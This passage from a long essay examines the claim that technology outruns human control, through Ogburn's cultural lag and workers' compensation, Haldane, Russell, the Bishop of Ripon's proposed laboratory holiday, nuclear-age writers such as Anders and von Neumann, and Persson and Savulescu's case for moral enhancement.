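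Ogburn wanted compensation on moral grounds, because modern industry caused the injuries and it was therefore "not just to make the workmen bear all the financial burden". He saw little reason to doubt that industry or the public could have borne the cost from the very beginning. But by that reasoning, the law was due as soon as there was machine industry, and 1850 is too late a date. An employer who considered the negligence law fair could accept every statistic in the chapter and still answer that compensation was never due.

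The length of the lag depends heavily on this choice:

| Choice of *a* | Reason for choosing it | Years until 1915 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1841 | An American employer first used the fellow-servant defence | 74 |
| 1850 | Start of Ogburn's range | 65 |
| 1870 | End of Ogburn's range | 45 |
| 1884 | Germany had a compensation plan that others could copy | 31 |

The year of the German plan, 1884, is probably the easiest starting date to defend, although Ogburn did not measure from it. A remedy existed by then, and American states later judged it good enough to adopt, so the date doesn't depend on an opinion about when accidents had become too numerous. Ogburn himself used the German plan to show that the idea was already available to the United States. Britain, France, Italy and several smaller countries passed compensation laws in the 1890s, and the United States was the last of the larger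 western nations to do so. Machinery alone can't explain the American delay if other industrial countries acted decades earlier.

It is less certain that an earlier law would have prevented accidents. Ogburn argued that employers who have to pay for injuries will try to avoid them, and noted that the American "safety-first" movement began at almost the same time as compensation. In a group of iron and steel plants, the frequency of accidents fell by about half from 1912 to 1917 and their severity by about a quarter. But both had been falling since 1907, before the state laws were in force, and Ogburn agreed that firms had other reasons to keep good workers uninjured. He also cited figures for 1906–10 in which the United States had more fatal accidents per million people than any of 23 other countries, and nearly twice as many as Germany. He thought the missing laws were very probably an important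 cause but not the only one. The stronger case for an earlier law is that it would have supported the injured, few of whom received much compensation under the old law.

The history of the three defences creates a problem for Ogburn's interpretation of the common law as old culture that "hung over" into the machine age. By his own account, the defences developed along with nineteenth-century industry, as employers sought protection against suits. The first English case came in 1837 and the first American case in 1841. The law of accidents had therefore responded to industry quite early, in the employers' favour, while a change that would cost them money came late.

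Some of Ogburn's general causes of lag are innocent. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and it takes time to change the habits of a large population. He mentioned a subway company that asked passengers to board through the end doors and leave through the middle ones, and gave up partly because there were too many people to retrain. But he also wrote that compensation would very probably have come sooner if everyone had been a worker at risk of injury. He noted that reforms that benefit poorer groups usually cost money that wealthier groups would have to provide.

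That comes close to the power explanation, because a remedy was available and workers needed it, but employers would have had to pay for it. Ogburn did not study who lobbied against the laws or what employers said in private, so his chapter can't show how much of the delay they caused. Still, it is better evidence that Americans put off a reform they could have made than that lawmakers couldn't keep up with machines.

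### The charge of subjectivity

Ogburn knew his method had weaknesses. Laws fit their conditions to varying degrees, material conditions often change gradually, and it is hard to say which parts of an institution such as the family are adaptive. He also saw that old arrangements will seem to lag whenever someone thinks of better ones, and he warned that "every suggested improvement does not prove that there is a lag".

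Ogburn offered several more examples without trying to measure them, and they vary in quality. A good one is the general property tax, under which states taxed all property at a single rate. This worked while people had little personal property and assessors could easily see it, but worked badly once much of their wealth was in stocks and bonds. In Cincinnati the assessed value of personal property fell from $67 million in 1866 to $45 million in 1892, while that of land and buildings rose from $66 million to $144 million. The tax was meant to reach all property, so Ogburn could judge that it was failing without supplying a standard of his own.

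The Hopi of Arizona are a much weaker case. They lived on top of mesas several hundred feet high and carried their water up from springs at the bottom. Ogburn supposed that they had settled there for protection from raids, and that by staying after the raids ended in the 1860s they had wasted half a century of labour. He was not certain that defence had been the reason, and if the Hopi had other reasons for living on the mesas, there may have been no lag.

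According to Bannister, sociologists in the 1930s, usually to Ogburn's left, questioned the usefulness and neutrality of the concept of cultural lag. The charge of bias was awkward for Ogburn. As president of the American Sociological Society, he had told his colleagues in 1929 that sociology was "not interested" in improving the world, only in discovering new knowledge. He had also warned in the preface to his book that prejudice was probably the greatest source of error in conclusions like his.

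The social psychologist Floyd Allport had raised a different objection in 1924. In a review also called *Social Change*, he praised the chapter on lag as brilliant and convincing, but complained that Ogburn's laws of culture described social change without explaining it, because they left out the behaviour of individuals. His objection seems right for industrial accidents. "Lag" is a name for the years between 1870 and 1915, but explaining those years would require knowing what particular judges, employers and legislators did.

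Later critics went further and argued that the theory cannot be tested. Brinkman and Brinkman (1997), two economists who defend it, quote the complaint that once a theory contains lags it can be "reconciled with virtually any configuration" of facts. Osborne (2023), in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, calls the hypothesis unmeasurable and unfalsifiable, and objects that introductory textbooks still lend it authority. This criticism is too harsh on the compensation study, because Ogburn's claim that liability law served injured workers badly could have turned out false, and he looked for the figures that would have shown this. But the length of the lag depends on his choice of 1850–70, which no figures could have refuted.

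Cultural lag nevertheless remained popular from the 1920s through the 1950s. Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, notes that many intellectuals kept treating it as valid after critics had shown how subjective it was. Alter argues that they did so because it combined social criticism with the appearance of objective measurement, which let social scientists take sides while seeming impartial. In the compensation chapter, for example, a reader can take "about a half-century" as a finding and overlook the opinion about justice on which it rests. Alter adds that the concept lost ground as faith in social progress declined, apart from a brief revival when atomic power arrived.

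Ogburn's government work also spread the idea of cultural lag. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) traces the idea through two federal reports, *Recent Social Trends* (1933) and *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), and through 1930s arguments about machines and unemployment. Legal scholars later took up a similar idea, which they called the pacing problem.

In the 1933 report, Ogburn and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan measured a different delay, the time from an invention's origin until it was ready for commerce. The median was 33 years. Both the origin and commercial readiness are events in the invention's history, so measuring this delay doesn't require judging when a law was due. The delay also gave Ogburn grounds for optimism. In the 1937 report he wrote that inventions came into full use slowly enough "to permit time for study and planning". A government that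 does nothing with three decades' notice can't easily blame the speed of technology.

### Ogburn's own doubts

Ogburn thought that most changes in his own time began with material culture, but he did not claim that material change always comes first. He wrote that people could in principle work out the adjustment beforehand, though this would take a great deal of planning, prediction and control. The French boiler rules of 1823 were close to an example of this. He also gave examples of beliefs shaping material culture, such as religious taboos against eating certain animals and the architecture of places of worship. Because inventions build on earlier inventions, he expected lags to pile up, perhaps until a revolution cleared many of them at once, but he said his analysis was not good enough for a definite prediction.

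Critics have often called Ogburn a technological determinist. Godin finds plenty of support for this, including Ogburn's 1938 remark that what people do "is likely to be determined by technology", but also many passages in which Ogburn treats technology as one cause among several. By the late 1940s Ogburn was writing that people had some freedom of choice.

Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, object to the metaphor because saying that one part of a culture lags suggests that it ought to catch up, when people might prefer to slow the part that is ahead. The warning is fair, but the committee behind *Recent Social Trends*, whose research Ogburn directed, had recommended both slowing changes that came too rapidly and speeding up those that lagged.

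Ogburn was equally careful with the idea, similar to the moral gap, that modern people are cave dwellers trying to live in a city. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* includes it among the "great questions" he listed for himself at a relatively early age. In 1922 he thought it very probable that human beings had changed little biologically since the last ice age, and he agreed that civilisation was recent and very different from the life of hunters. Allport doubted that human beings had changed so little, because Ogburn had inferred this partly from skeletons, which are poor evidence about minds.

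But Ogburn denied that the two premises proved people unsuited to modern life. Nobody knew how well the hunters had been suited to their own way of life. An old instinct may find a new outlet, such as exercising in a gymnasium instead of hunting, or working off anger in a competitive game. A person's character can change greatly within a lifetime, even if what people inherit stays the same for thousands of years. People can also alter their culture to suit their nature.

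Ogburn then looked for direct evidence in nervous illness and insanity. According to Allport's summary, army boards had rejected a larger share of men from cities than from the country for nervous and mental disease, which might mean that city life was harmful. But hospital admissions could not show whether insanity was increasing, and observers had also found neurotic tendencies among "primitive" peoples. Ogburn reached no conclusion about how badly human nature and modern culture were matched. He wrote that the cave-dweller theory might or might not have a good deal of truth in it, and that it was so general "as to be dangerous as a social philosophy" if people applied it without studying the particular problem.

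## The British quarrel over science in the 1920s

Ogburn thought the cave-dweller theory too general to act on, but people in Britain were arguing publicly about a very similar idea. Armies in the First World War had used poison gas, aircraft and high explosive, much of it developed by chemists and engineers. Between 1923 and 1927, a biochemist, a philosopher and a bishop each asked whether people were fit to have such powers. All three believed in some form of the moral gap but disagreed about what could close it.

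### Haldane's *Daedalus*

On 4 February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society. The published version, *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924), begins with two memories of the war years. In the first, of a battle in 1915, the shell-bursts looked like the main actors and the men like their servants. In the second, three guests at a dance in India went out to look at a new star. The popular theory was that two stars had collided, but Haldane wondered whether the cause was "a too successful experiment" with radioactivity by the inhabitants of some planet.

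Haldane's book went through nine American printings in just over a year and became known for its optimism. Rubin (2005), in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, thinks that reputation is only half right, because Haldane was open about the horrors science might bring.

Haldane expected biology to matter more than physics in the coming decades. He put many of his forecasts into an imaginary essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years in the future. In the essay, a biologist invents an alga in 1940 that takes nitrogen from the air and doubles wheat yields. It escapes into the ocean, turns the sea purple and helps to ruin the farming countries. The first child grown outside the womb follows in 1951. In his own voice, Haldane predicted that factories would make a complete human diet from coal and atmospheric nitrogen within about 120 years. He also expected England to run on windmills in four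 hundred years, with surplus power stored as liquid hydrogen.

He thought that morals would change too, because they always had. People at first find a biological invention disgusting, and later they defend it as natural. His example was drinking cow's milk, but as Rubin says, he had no evidence that anyone ever found milk revolting. Epidemics are a better example. When nobody knew how to stop a disease, accepting it was a religious virtue, but once people understood hygiene, doing nothing became an offence. He thought patriotism had likewise stopped being a virtue as weapons improved.

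Haldane's general principle was that an increase in human power can make a good action bad. This explains how constant character and growing power could together create danger, which Churchill later argued they did, though the one does not follow from the other two alone. A man who loves his country as much as his grandfather did, and acts on that love in the same spirit, will do far more damage with a bomber than his grandfather did with a musket.

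Haldane then took up the objection that man armed with science is "like a baby with a box of matches". His reply was roughly this:

1. Applied science makes existing evils, such as war, more destructive.
2. People put up with an evil for as long as they can, whatever prophets and poets tell them.
3. When the evil becomes unbearable, ordinary people put an end to it.
4. Therefore science brings about moral progress that preaching could not.

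His evidence was the League of Nations. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries, but governments set up the beginnings of an international authority only after chemists and aircraft designers had made war so terrible. He accepted that morality had fallen behind technical power, but argued that the danger itself would tend to close the gap. He was hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers", and he did not promise that this would happen in time. It might take "another world-war or two" to persuade the majority, and such a war might destroy the chance of world government for a couple of thousand years.

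The third premise is the weak one, because a country that has lost a war may decide that it needs better weapons instead of learning to avoid war. Rubin raises a different difficulty. If all moral standards are provisional, as Haldane thought, it is unclear what standard people will use to recognise an injustice as intolerable. This matters less for war, since nearly everybody objects to being bombed, than for harm that falls on somebody else. For example, the acid vapour from the French soda works was unbearable to the neighbours, but the people who could have stopped it lived elsewhere.

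Haldane also thought that a sufficiently universal protest could still stop research, because science was a recent activity and public opinion had all but suppressed it in the Middle Ages. But he did not expect such a protest to succeed, since capitalists would protect scientists for the profits and rival nations would not give up the advantages. He believed research would continue because powerful people wanted it to, so he was not quite a technological determinist.

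### Russell's *Icarus*

The philosopher Bertrand Russell answered Haldane in a lecture for the Fabian Society, a socialist organisation, in a series called "Is Civilization Decaying?" In Greek myth, Daedalus taught his son Icarus to fly, and Icarus died through his own rashness. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) feared the same fate for the populations whom scientists had taught to fly. He said his long experience of statesmen and government had made him doubt that anyone would use science mainly to make people happy, and he expected dominant groups to use it to increase their power.

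Russell thought people had used the extra productivity that science gave them first to support a larger population, then for more comfort, and then for war. Science had also strengthened whoever was at the centre of an organisation. Before the telegraph, an ambassador often had to act without waiting for instructions, and the governor of a distant province decided most questions alone. By 1924 a government could send orders at once, and send troops by rail if anyone disobeyed.

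His main argument is short:

1. Science helps the holders of power to get more of what they already want.
2. At present they mainly want to defeat rival groups, which makes the world worse.
3. Therefore, at present, science does harm.

Russell wrote that "science is no substitute for virtue" and that, where kindly impulses are missing, it "only makes men more cleverly diabolic". The danger he described does not depend on ignorance, since a ruler who understood a new weapon perfectly would be more dangerous than one who did not.

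Russell then considered whether science could supply the virtue. If kindness depends on the glands, he suggested, a secret society of physiologists could kidnap the world's rulers on a given day and inject them with benevolence. But the physiologists would first have to inject themselves, because otherwise they would prefer to earn titles and fortunes by making army recruits more ferocious. He concluded that only kindness could save the world, and that people who knew how to produce it would not do so unless they were already kind.

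Russell's view shares with the power explanation the idea that the trouble lies with those in charge. But the power explanation holds that they gain from the danger, while Russell thought they often lost by it. Two rival oil companies, he argued, would make more money if they combined, just as two football teams would score more goals if they took turns shooting into both nets. They don't combine because the people running them enjoy the contest. He compared this rivalry to the appetite of dogs, which overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce appetite to survive. Human rivalry had similarly become dangerous in an industrial world. His position is therefore mostly the moral gap explanation, but he adds that the character of those with power matters most.

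Ogburn's objection to the cave-dweller theory applies here, since an old instinct can find a new outlet, such as football, that is fairly harmless. The circular argument about kindness is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on people being either kind or unkind. Most are somewhere in between, and a moderately kind physiologist might well prefer the benevolence injection.

Russell's own story about Quaker shopkeepers suggests another way out. They charged every customer the same fixed price because they thought it a lie to ask for more than they would accept. Customers found this so convenient that the shopkeepers grew rich. Competitors who noticed could then copy them out of greed, so a practice begun by a few scrupulous people could spread among people who did not share their scruples.

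Russell's only solid hope was that one group, perhaps the United States, would conquer everyone else and gradually become a tolerable world government. Rubin asks why rivalry would not return as soon as the conquerors relaxed, and on Russell's view of human nature it probably would. Despite his appeal to kindness, Russell also favoured such a government because it might make "subject races" have fewer children.

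### How the predictions turned out

Both books contain forecasts definite enough to check.

| Prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Haldane: England may run on wind power, stored as hydrogen, in four hundred years | By 2024 wind supplied more than a quarter of Britain's electricity, though hardly any of it went into hydrogen |
| Haldane: energy from induced radioactivity will probably not be commercial | Calder Hall, a nuclear power station in Cumberland, began supplying the public grid in 1956 |
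| Haldane: a new alga doubles wheat yields from 1940 | Nobody produced one; artificial fertiliser and new varieties of wheat raised yields instead |
| Haldane: in the next war "no one will be behind the front line" | Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain alone between 1939 and 1945 |
| Russell: birth control will probably bring a stationary population to most white nations within fifty years | By 1974 American, British and West German birth rates were too low to replace the population, but the American population was still growing |
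| Russell: governments will sterilise people they call imbeciles, then widen the category | Germany passed a sterilisation law in 1933 and used it on about 400,000 people |

Russell's forecast about sterilisation was close even in its details. He had said that officials would go on to include epileptics and alcoholics, and eventually anyone who failed the usual school examinations. The German law covered hereditary epilepsy and severe alcoholism, and examiners tested for "feeble-mindedness" partly with general-knowledge questions like those taught at school. He also expected governments to sterilise rebels, but the law did not provide for that. Several American states already had sterilisation laws when he wrote, so he was reasoning about how officials would use a power that some of them already held.

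Luck explains some of the successful predictions. Haldane's undergraduate reports that a League of Nations decree abolished infectious disease worldwide in 1958, although parts of India stayed unhealthy until about 1980. The Soviet Union actually proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The matching dates are a coincidence, and most other infectious diseases still exist.

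These few cases suggest that the effects of inventions on people are easier to foresee than the inventions themselves, the opposite of what Churchill thought. The two best forecasts, about bombing and sterilisation, concerned what governments would do with existing techniques. Haldane did worse at predicting what scientists would invent, even though he was a scientist. Six predictions are far too few to settle the matter, but they count against the strongest form of the foresight gap, the claim that nobody can say anything useful beforehand.

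The Second World War also tested Haldane's argument. He was right that war would reach everyone, and governments founded the United Nations at the end of the war, much as they had founded the League after the first. But too few people had learned the lesson of the first war to prevent the second. The inhabitants of bombed British and German cities did not force an end to the fighting either, though the third premise suggests they would have.

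### The Bishop of Ripon's ten-year holiday

The British Association for the Advancement of Science held a large public meeting in a different city each year, and in 1927 it met at Leeds. Its president, the anatomist Sir Arthur Keith, defended Darwin's account of human descent in his address. On Sunday 4 September Arthur Burroughs, the Bishop of Ripon, preached the meeting's traditional sermon.

Collins (1978), in *The British Association for the Advancement of Science and Public Attitudes*, describes the sermon's theme as the excessive success of science, which was changing society faster than people could change themselves. Burroughs asked whether it was safe to go on enlarging man's body without some hope of saving his soul. According to *Bishop's Hint to Scientists*, a report in the Auckland newspaper the Sun, he said that people could live quite happily if aviation, wireless and television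 advanced no further. "At the risk of being lynched", he suggested closing every physical and chemical laboratory for perhaps ten years and putting the energy that went into research into recovering "the lost art of getting on together". He said that people outside scientific circles would not necessarily be less happy as a result.

Burroughs worded that last claim very cautiously. He did not say that a pause would make people happier, or that scientists had a duty to stop. In a 1930 letter to the American physicist Robert Millikan, which Collins quotes, he insisted that he had made the remark "with a broad smile".

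Newspapers preferred to report a dispute about evolution. *Bishop's Hint to Scientists* introduced the sermon as part of a "controversial clash" that Keith's address had provoked. The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) had already tried to correct this account within a week of the sermon. It pointed out that Burroughs had not mentioned Darwinism and had exempted physiological research from the holiday. He had argued that human nature could not yet safely use the powers it was receiving. Time's *At Leeds* also noted that he was protesting about something much broader than evolution, but quoted the New York Times's view that he "can hardly have been serious". The story kept changing as people retold it. *World Chaos*, a later book about the responsibility of science for the world's troubles, gives the length of the proposed holiday as half a century instead of ten years.

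Keith took the sermon personally. In the Sun (Auckland)'s *No Rest* (1927), he called it a "bitter attack" on his address and typical of the Church, which he said did not realise that "we cannot rest. Nothing can rest." He was arguing that scientists cannot stop because everything in nature keeps changing. That doesn't follow, because even if evolution never rests, a laboratory closes when nobody pays for it. Keith was closer to technological determinism than Haldane, who had given a much better reason four years earlier for expecting research to continue.

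The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains going at 40 miles an hour. We can infer little about a new alarm over speed from an earlier one that was mistaken, and some people were right to worry about early railways.

In Collins's account, many of the critics attacked ideas Burroughs had not put forward. After 1927 the Association's president was almost obliged to defend science in the annual address. In 1928, for example, the physicist William Bragg told members that science was there "to keep body and soul together". Collins cites the historian Carroll Pursell, who thought that scientists had either greatly overestimated the support for a pause or found it useful to attack an idea with so little support. The mathematician Horace Lamb had already conceded part of Burroughs's case in 1925, when he said as president that science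 could not claim to improve human nature, and that higher considerations must decide how people used its gifts.

### Would a pause have worked?

Burroughs's argument is an almost pure version of the moral gap. He assumed that scientific power was growing faster than moral and spiritual strength, and that the difference was dangerous. He concluded that slowing science might do no harm and could give moral and spiritual strength a chance to catch up, though this would work only if that strength was growing.

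Closing the laboratories would at best have stopped capability from rising, so the gap between capability and control would have narrowed only if control had improved in the meantime. Capability might have risen anyway, because the bishop did not propose to close the factories, and a country can build thousands more aircraft without discovering anything new.

He did suggest that K might rise if scientists turned their patience and ingenuity to the problem of living together. But he did not explain how a chemist would contribute, and skill in measuring gases is not obviously useful for reconciling France and Germany. Ultimately, he thought, only a personal God could save man, and he told the Evening Standard afterwards that "a change of mind in man" was necessary. The churches had long been working on that while the laboratories were open, and his proposal included no new method for them to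 use.

A ten-year holiday that began in September 1927 would have ended in September 1937. In that time Japan invaded Manchuria, Hitler took power in Germany, and the League failed to stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia. No discovery in physics or chemistry after 1927 seems to have caused any of these events. People would probably have been worse at getting on together when the laboratories reopened than when they closed.

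The pause would have had other effects, good and bad, that nobody in 1927 could have foreseen. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932, and without that discovery they would probably not have had an atomic bomb by 1945. But in the same year, chemists at a German dye company made Prontosil, the first sulphonamide drug against bacterial infections. Burroughs meant to spare medical research, but this drug came from the kind of laboratory he wanted to shut.

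Haldane and Russell would each have had reason to reject the plan. Haldane thought people improve their morals only when science makes their vices unbearable, so on his view a pause would remove the pressure to improve. Russell thought the trouble lay in the purposes of those in power, and the same sort of people would be in power when the pause ended. Any country that closed its laboratories would also have had to trust its rivals to do the same, although mistrust between nations was a large part of the problem.

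A pause is easier to defend when it gives people time to finish a definite job. If the invented town of Barlow, which was 20 boiler inspections short, had stopped installing boilers while it trained more inspectors, the council would have known when to start again. Geneticists in the 1970s had a roughly similar task when they held back certain experiments until they could agree on safety rules. Burroughs specified how long his pause would last, but he had no way of telling whether people had become wise enough by the end of it.

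The idea became more popular in the Depression, when many Americans blamed machines for unemployment. Kevles found in *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's* that the press and the pulpit gave it more attention then than they had in the 1920s. One supporter was the writer G. K. Chesterton, who said that modern man was "a savage who is struck by lightning". Haldane had suspected in *Daedalus* that Chesterton wanted to revive the medieval hostility to research.

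By then American science was taking an unplanned partial holiday. Congress cut the budgets of the federal scientific agencies by an average of 12.5 per cent, and the Bureau of Standards received almost 26 per cent less than in 1931. Kevles adds that Washington University in St Louis could not afford to equip all of its new physics building and let children use the third floor as a skating rink. These cuts disprove Keith's claim that science could not rest, but they are not a fair trial of the bishop's plan, because the money was gone and nobody spent it on learning to live together.

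## Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb, which the discovery of the neutron made possible, killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people at Hiroshima in 1945. It has been the best example supporting the claim that technology outruns human control ever since. The historian Jill Lepore wrote in *These Truths* (2018) that the bomb opened an era in which "technological change wildly outpaced the human capacity for moral reckoning".

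The dates make that judgement harder to accept. In March 1945 American aircraft burned about as many people to death in Tokyo in a single night using incendiary bombs, which were not new. If there was a moral failure, it came before the new technology. Some scientists also considered the consequences before the bomb was used. In June a committee in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb somewhere uninhabited, warning that a surprise attack would start an arms race and that America's lead might last only three or four years. The government preferred the advice of other scientists, who saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on a target. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

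The foresight gap explains only part of the danger. Nobody in 1945 realised that smoke from burning cities might block the sun and ruin harvests, which scientists worked out only in the 1980s. But people had predicted the arms race in writing before the first bomb fell, and it is harder to explain how people could know this and carry on.

### Anders on the limits of feeling

Günther Anders built his philosophy around that problem. He had studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, fled Germany in 1933, and settled in Vienna in 1950 after years of exile in America. His main book, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, came out in German in 1956 and in English only in 2025. Dawsey (2026) explains in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that Anders thought each human faculty has its own range and elasticity, and that the Promethean gap opens when one faculty outgrows the rest. He listed gaps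 between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the machine and the human body.

The argument about the bomb is clearest in an essay that Anders published in English the same year, *Reflections on the H Bomb*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone about to kill a person can picture the result and dread it, and this often prevents the killing.
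2. Imagination and feeling have a limited range. People can mourn or repent one death, but not a million.
3. The power to produce and destroy has no such limit.
4. Past a certain size, therefore, a deed meets less inner resistance the bigger it is.

Anders wrote that people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city out of existence. His argument requires horror to shrink as the number of victims grows. If it merely levelled off, an official ordering the deaths of 100,000 people would still feel as much horror as at ordering one death, and that would stop most officials.

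Some evidence suggests that compassion does shrink as the number of victims grows. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people gave an average of $2.38 to help one named hungry girl, $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 when they were shown both. Giving to charity is very different from launching a missile, though, and President Truman doesn't fit Anders's argument well, because he seems to have felt something about deaths on a large scale, although only after both atomic bombs had been dropped. The day after the Nagasaki bombing, he ordered that there be no more atomic attacks without his express authority. His commerce secretary wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

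Schraube (2005), in *Torturing things until they confess*, points out that Anders traced the gap partly to the limits of human psychology and partly to the way people now organise work. Thousands of people contribute to a bomb, each doing one job conscientiously, and hardly any of them can see the whole. Anders concluded that blaming such a person for lacking a conscience makes no more sense than calling a hand a coward. The two explanations need different remedies. If the problem is divided labour, telling workers what they are making might help, even if their feelings never grow.

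He applied both explanations to the Nazi genocide, which he thought people could carry out precisely because it was too monstrous for them to imagine. The explanations fit a clerk who scheduled the trains, but not the German units that shot more than a million Jews at close range. The men in those units looked at their victims as they shot them, and didn't need scale or machinery to make the killing possible.

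Anders's demands follow from his diagnosis. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he tells readers to make "Atom" their first thought on waking and to force their imagination to stretch until it can take in what they can do. They should have the courage to be afraid, an idea that Hans Jonas later made into a rule for decisions. They should refuse to leave the matter to politicians and generals, who are no better than anyone else at imagining the end of the world. They should also stop calling the bomb a weapon, because a weapon is a means to an end, and a nuclear war would destroy every end that anyone could fight it for.

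He did not think disarmament would be enough. Even if governments stopped testing and producing bombs and destroyed every one they had, people would still know how to build them. The task was therefore to keep people from ever using the bomb, even though they would always be able to.

Anders admitted that he did not know whether imagination can stretch this far. He said that only repeated attempts, which he called spiritual exercises, would settle it. President Reagan made something like such an attempt in October 1983, when he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. In 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The film was at most a small part of the reason, because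 he had disliked nuclear weapons for years. But his diary entry also shows a difficulty for Anders, which is that picturing the horror vividly can lead people to arm as well as to disarm.

Critics on the left have objected that Anders blames human nature for what particular people do. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class problem of the atom bomb from a proletarian one. Dawsey replies that blaming a universal failure of comprehension leaves out capitalism and class conflict, and therefore who gains from a technology. Schraube thinks Anders risks technological determinism by studying machines much more closely than the people who live with them. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, reads him more kindly, as someone who thought society and technology shape each other, and notes that he exaggerated on purpose.

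Anders's exaggeration matters only where he treats a general and a baker as equally incompetent. Much of nuclear safety depends on knowing about switches, radar and chains of command, though he may be right that a general can no more imagine a million deaths than a baker can.

### Von Neumann's crowded globe

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the plutonium bomb, sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1955. That year, he wrote in *Can We Survive Technology?* that the crisis "does not arise from accidental events or human errors". He attributed it to geography and politics.

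Von Neumann argued that because human reactions and habits change very little, people mostly used faster machines to operate over a larger area, not to finish sooner. For two centuries, industry had spread into new territory and political units had grown to match, which relieved the tensions that new technology created. But by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a serious military defeat. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900, and that industry and political units would then have no room left to expand.

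Ogburn tried to measure how late legislatures respond to technology, but von Neumann's version of the institutional gap is that their jurisdictions are too small. Even a parliament that passed a perfect law the morning after an invention would have no authority over another country's bombers.

Von Neumann did not think that banning dangerous technologies would work. He argued that useful and harmful techniques were too closely linked to be kept apart for long, and he thought that even military secrecy lasted only about five years. A ban would also have to hold worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their disputes. He also thought industrial civilisation was too attached to progress to accept a ban. He would have preferred to abolish war, but he noted that the revulsion against it after 1918 had lasted less than twenty years.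 He concluded that survival would depend on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, supports him on one point, since the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But he seems to have been too pessimistic about agreements between sovereign states. Most countries that could build a bomb have promised not to and let inspectors check, without a world government forcing them to.

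His forecasts were uneven, as he had said forecasts would be. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He also thought governments would probably control the climate deliberately within a few decades, and that this might make the nuclear problem look simple.

Anders would have asked who was going to make all the correct decisions. The question is especially fair to ask of von Neumann, who, according to his obituary in *Life*, had argued around 1950 for bombing the Soviet Union immediately.

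### Giants, infants and Stone Age emotions

Most public statements about the bomb have blamed morals rather than imagination or geography. The best-known is the *Armistice Day Address* (Bradley, 1948), which General Omar Bradley, then the US Army's chief of staff, gave in Boston on 10 November 1948, the eve of Armistice Day. He said that knowledge of science had "clearly outstripped our capacity to control it" and that the world was one of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". The Spectator (1948) commented that people had said such things before, perhaps rather often, but not with the same authority.

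Those lines take up one paragraph of a speech that is mainly about the Soviet Union. Bradley reminded his audience that the United States had offered to put atomic energy under international control, with inspections, and that the offer had failed. So by his own account, a means of control was available and a government turned it down. The dispute was about sovereignty and trust, and it is not obvious that more moral teaching would have settled it.

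In his Nobel lecture, *The quest for peace and justice*, Martin Luther King (1964) described the moral gap more broadly. He said that humanity had to eliminate its "moral and spiritual 'lag'", which he found in racial injustice and poverty as well as in war. He also said that people had become morally poorer as they became materially richer, but his own examples are evidence against this. They included the end of colonial rule across much of Africa, the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools, and the Civil Rights Act that Congress had passed that summer. These were large moral improvements within about ten years, and a movement of fairly ordinary people had brought some of them about. King said that the world had the resources to end poverty and lacked only the will, which is close to the power explanation if one asks whose will he meant.

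The biologist E. O. Wilson combined several versions of the claim in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), where he wrote that humanity has "Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology". The line is good, but it is not an argument. Ninety years earlier, Ogburn had doubted that human nature must be unsuitable because it is old, and it is unclear how medieval institutions are when they use satellites and on-site inspectors.

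### The proposal to improve human morals

Two philosophers, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, did turn the idea into an argument, in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) and a series of papers. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, a short essay with the same title as the book, begin with the small, close-knit groups in which people lived for most of the past 150,000 years. Evolution fitted human moral dispositions to that life. The fuller case appears in Persson and Savulescu (2011), *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, and in outline it runs:

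1. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent.
2. Science keeps increasing the number of people who could do enormous harm. The worst case is what the two philosophers call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever.
3. Human morality suits small groups with simple tools, so people care mostly about those near them and about the near future.
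4. Among billions of people, a few will want to do enormous harm.
5. Moral education alone will probably not remove the danger.
6. Therefore people should look for drugs, genetic changes or other biological means of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

They illustrate the first premise with a car. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. They also compare life to a house of cards, where removing one card brings it down but keeping it up requires every card to stay in place. A killer therefore takes away a person's whole future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the countless conditions for it.

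The bioethicist John Harris called the premise manifestly absurd. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) points out that anyone who raises the alarm in a burning school can save hundreds of people in minutes. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa tackled a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answered that such chances are rare and depend on someone else creating the danger first. They are right that ordinary people rarely get the chance, but the benefits can be very large, as Harris argued. Smallpox was killing around two million people a year when the World Health Organization began its final campaign in 1967. At that rate, its absence since 1977 has saved nearly 100 million lives.

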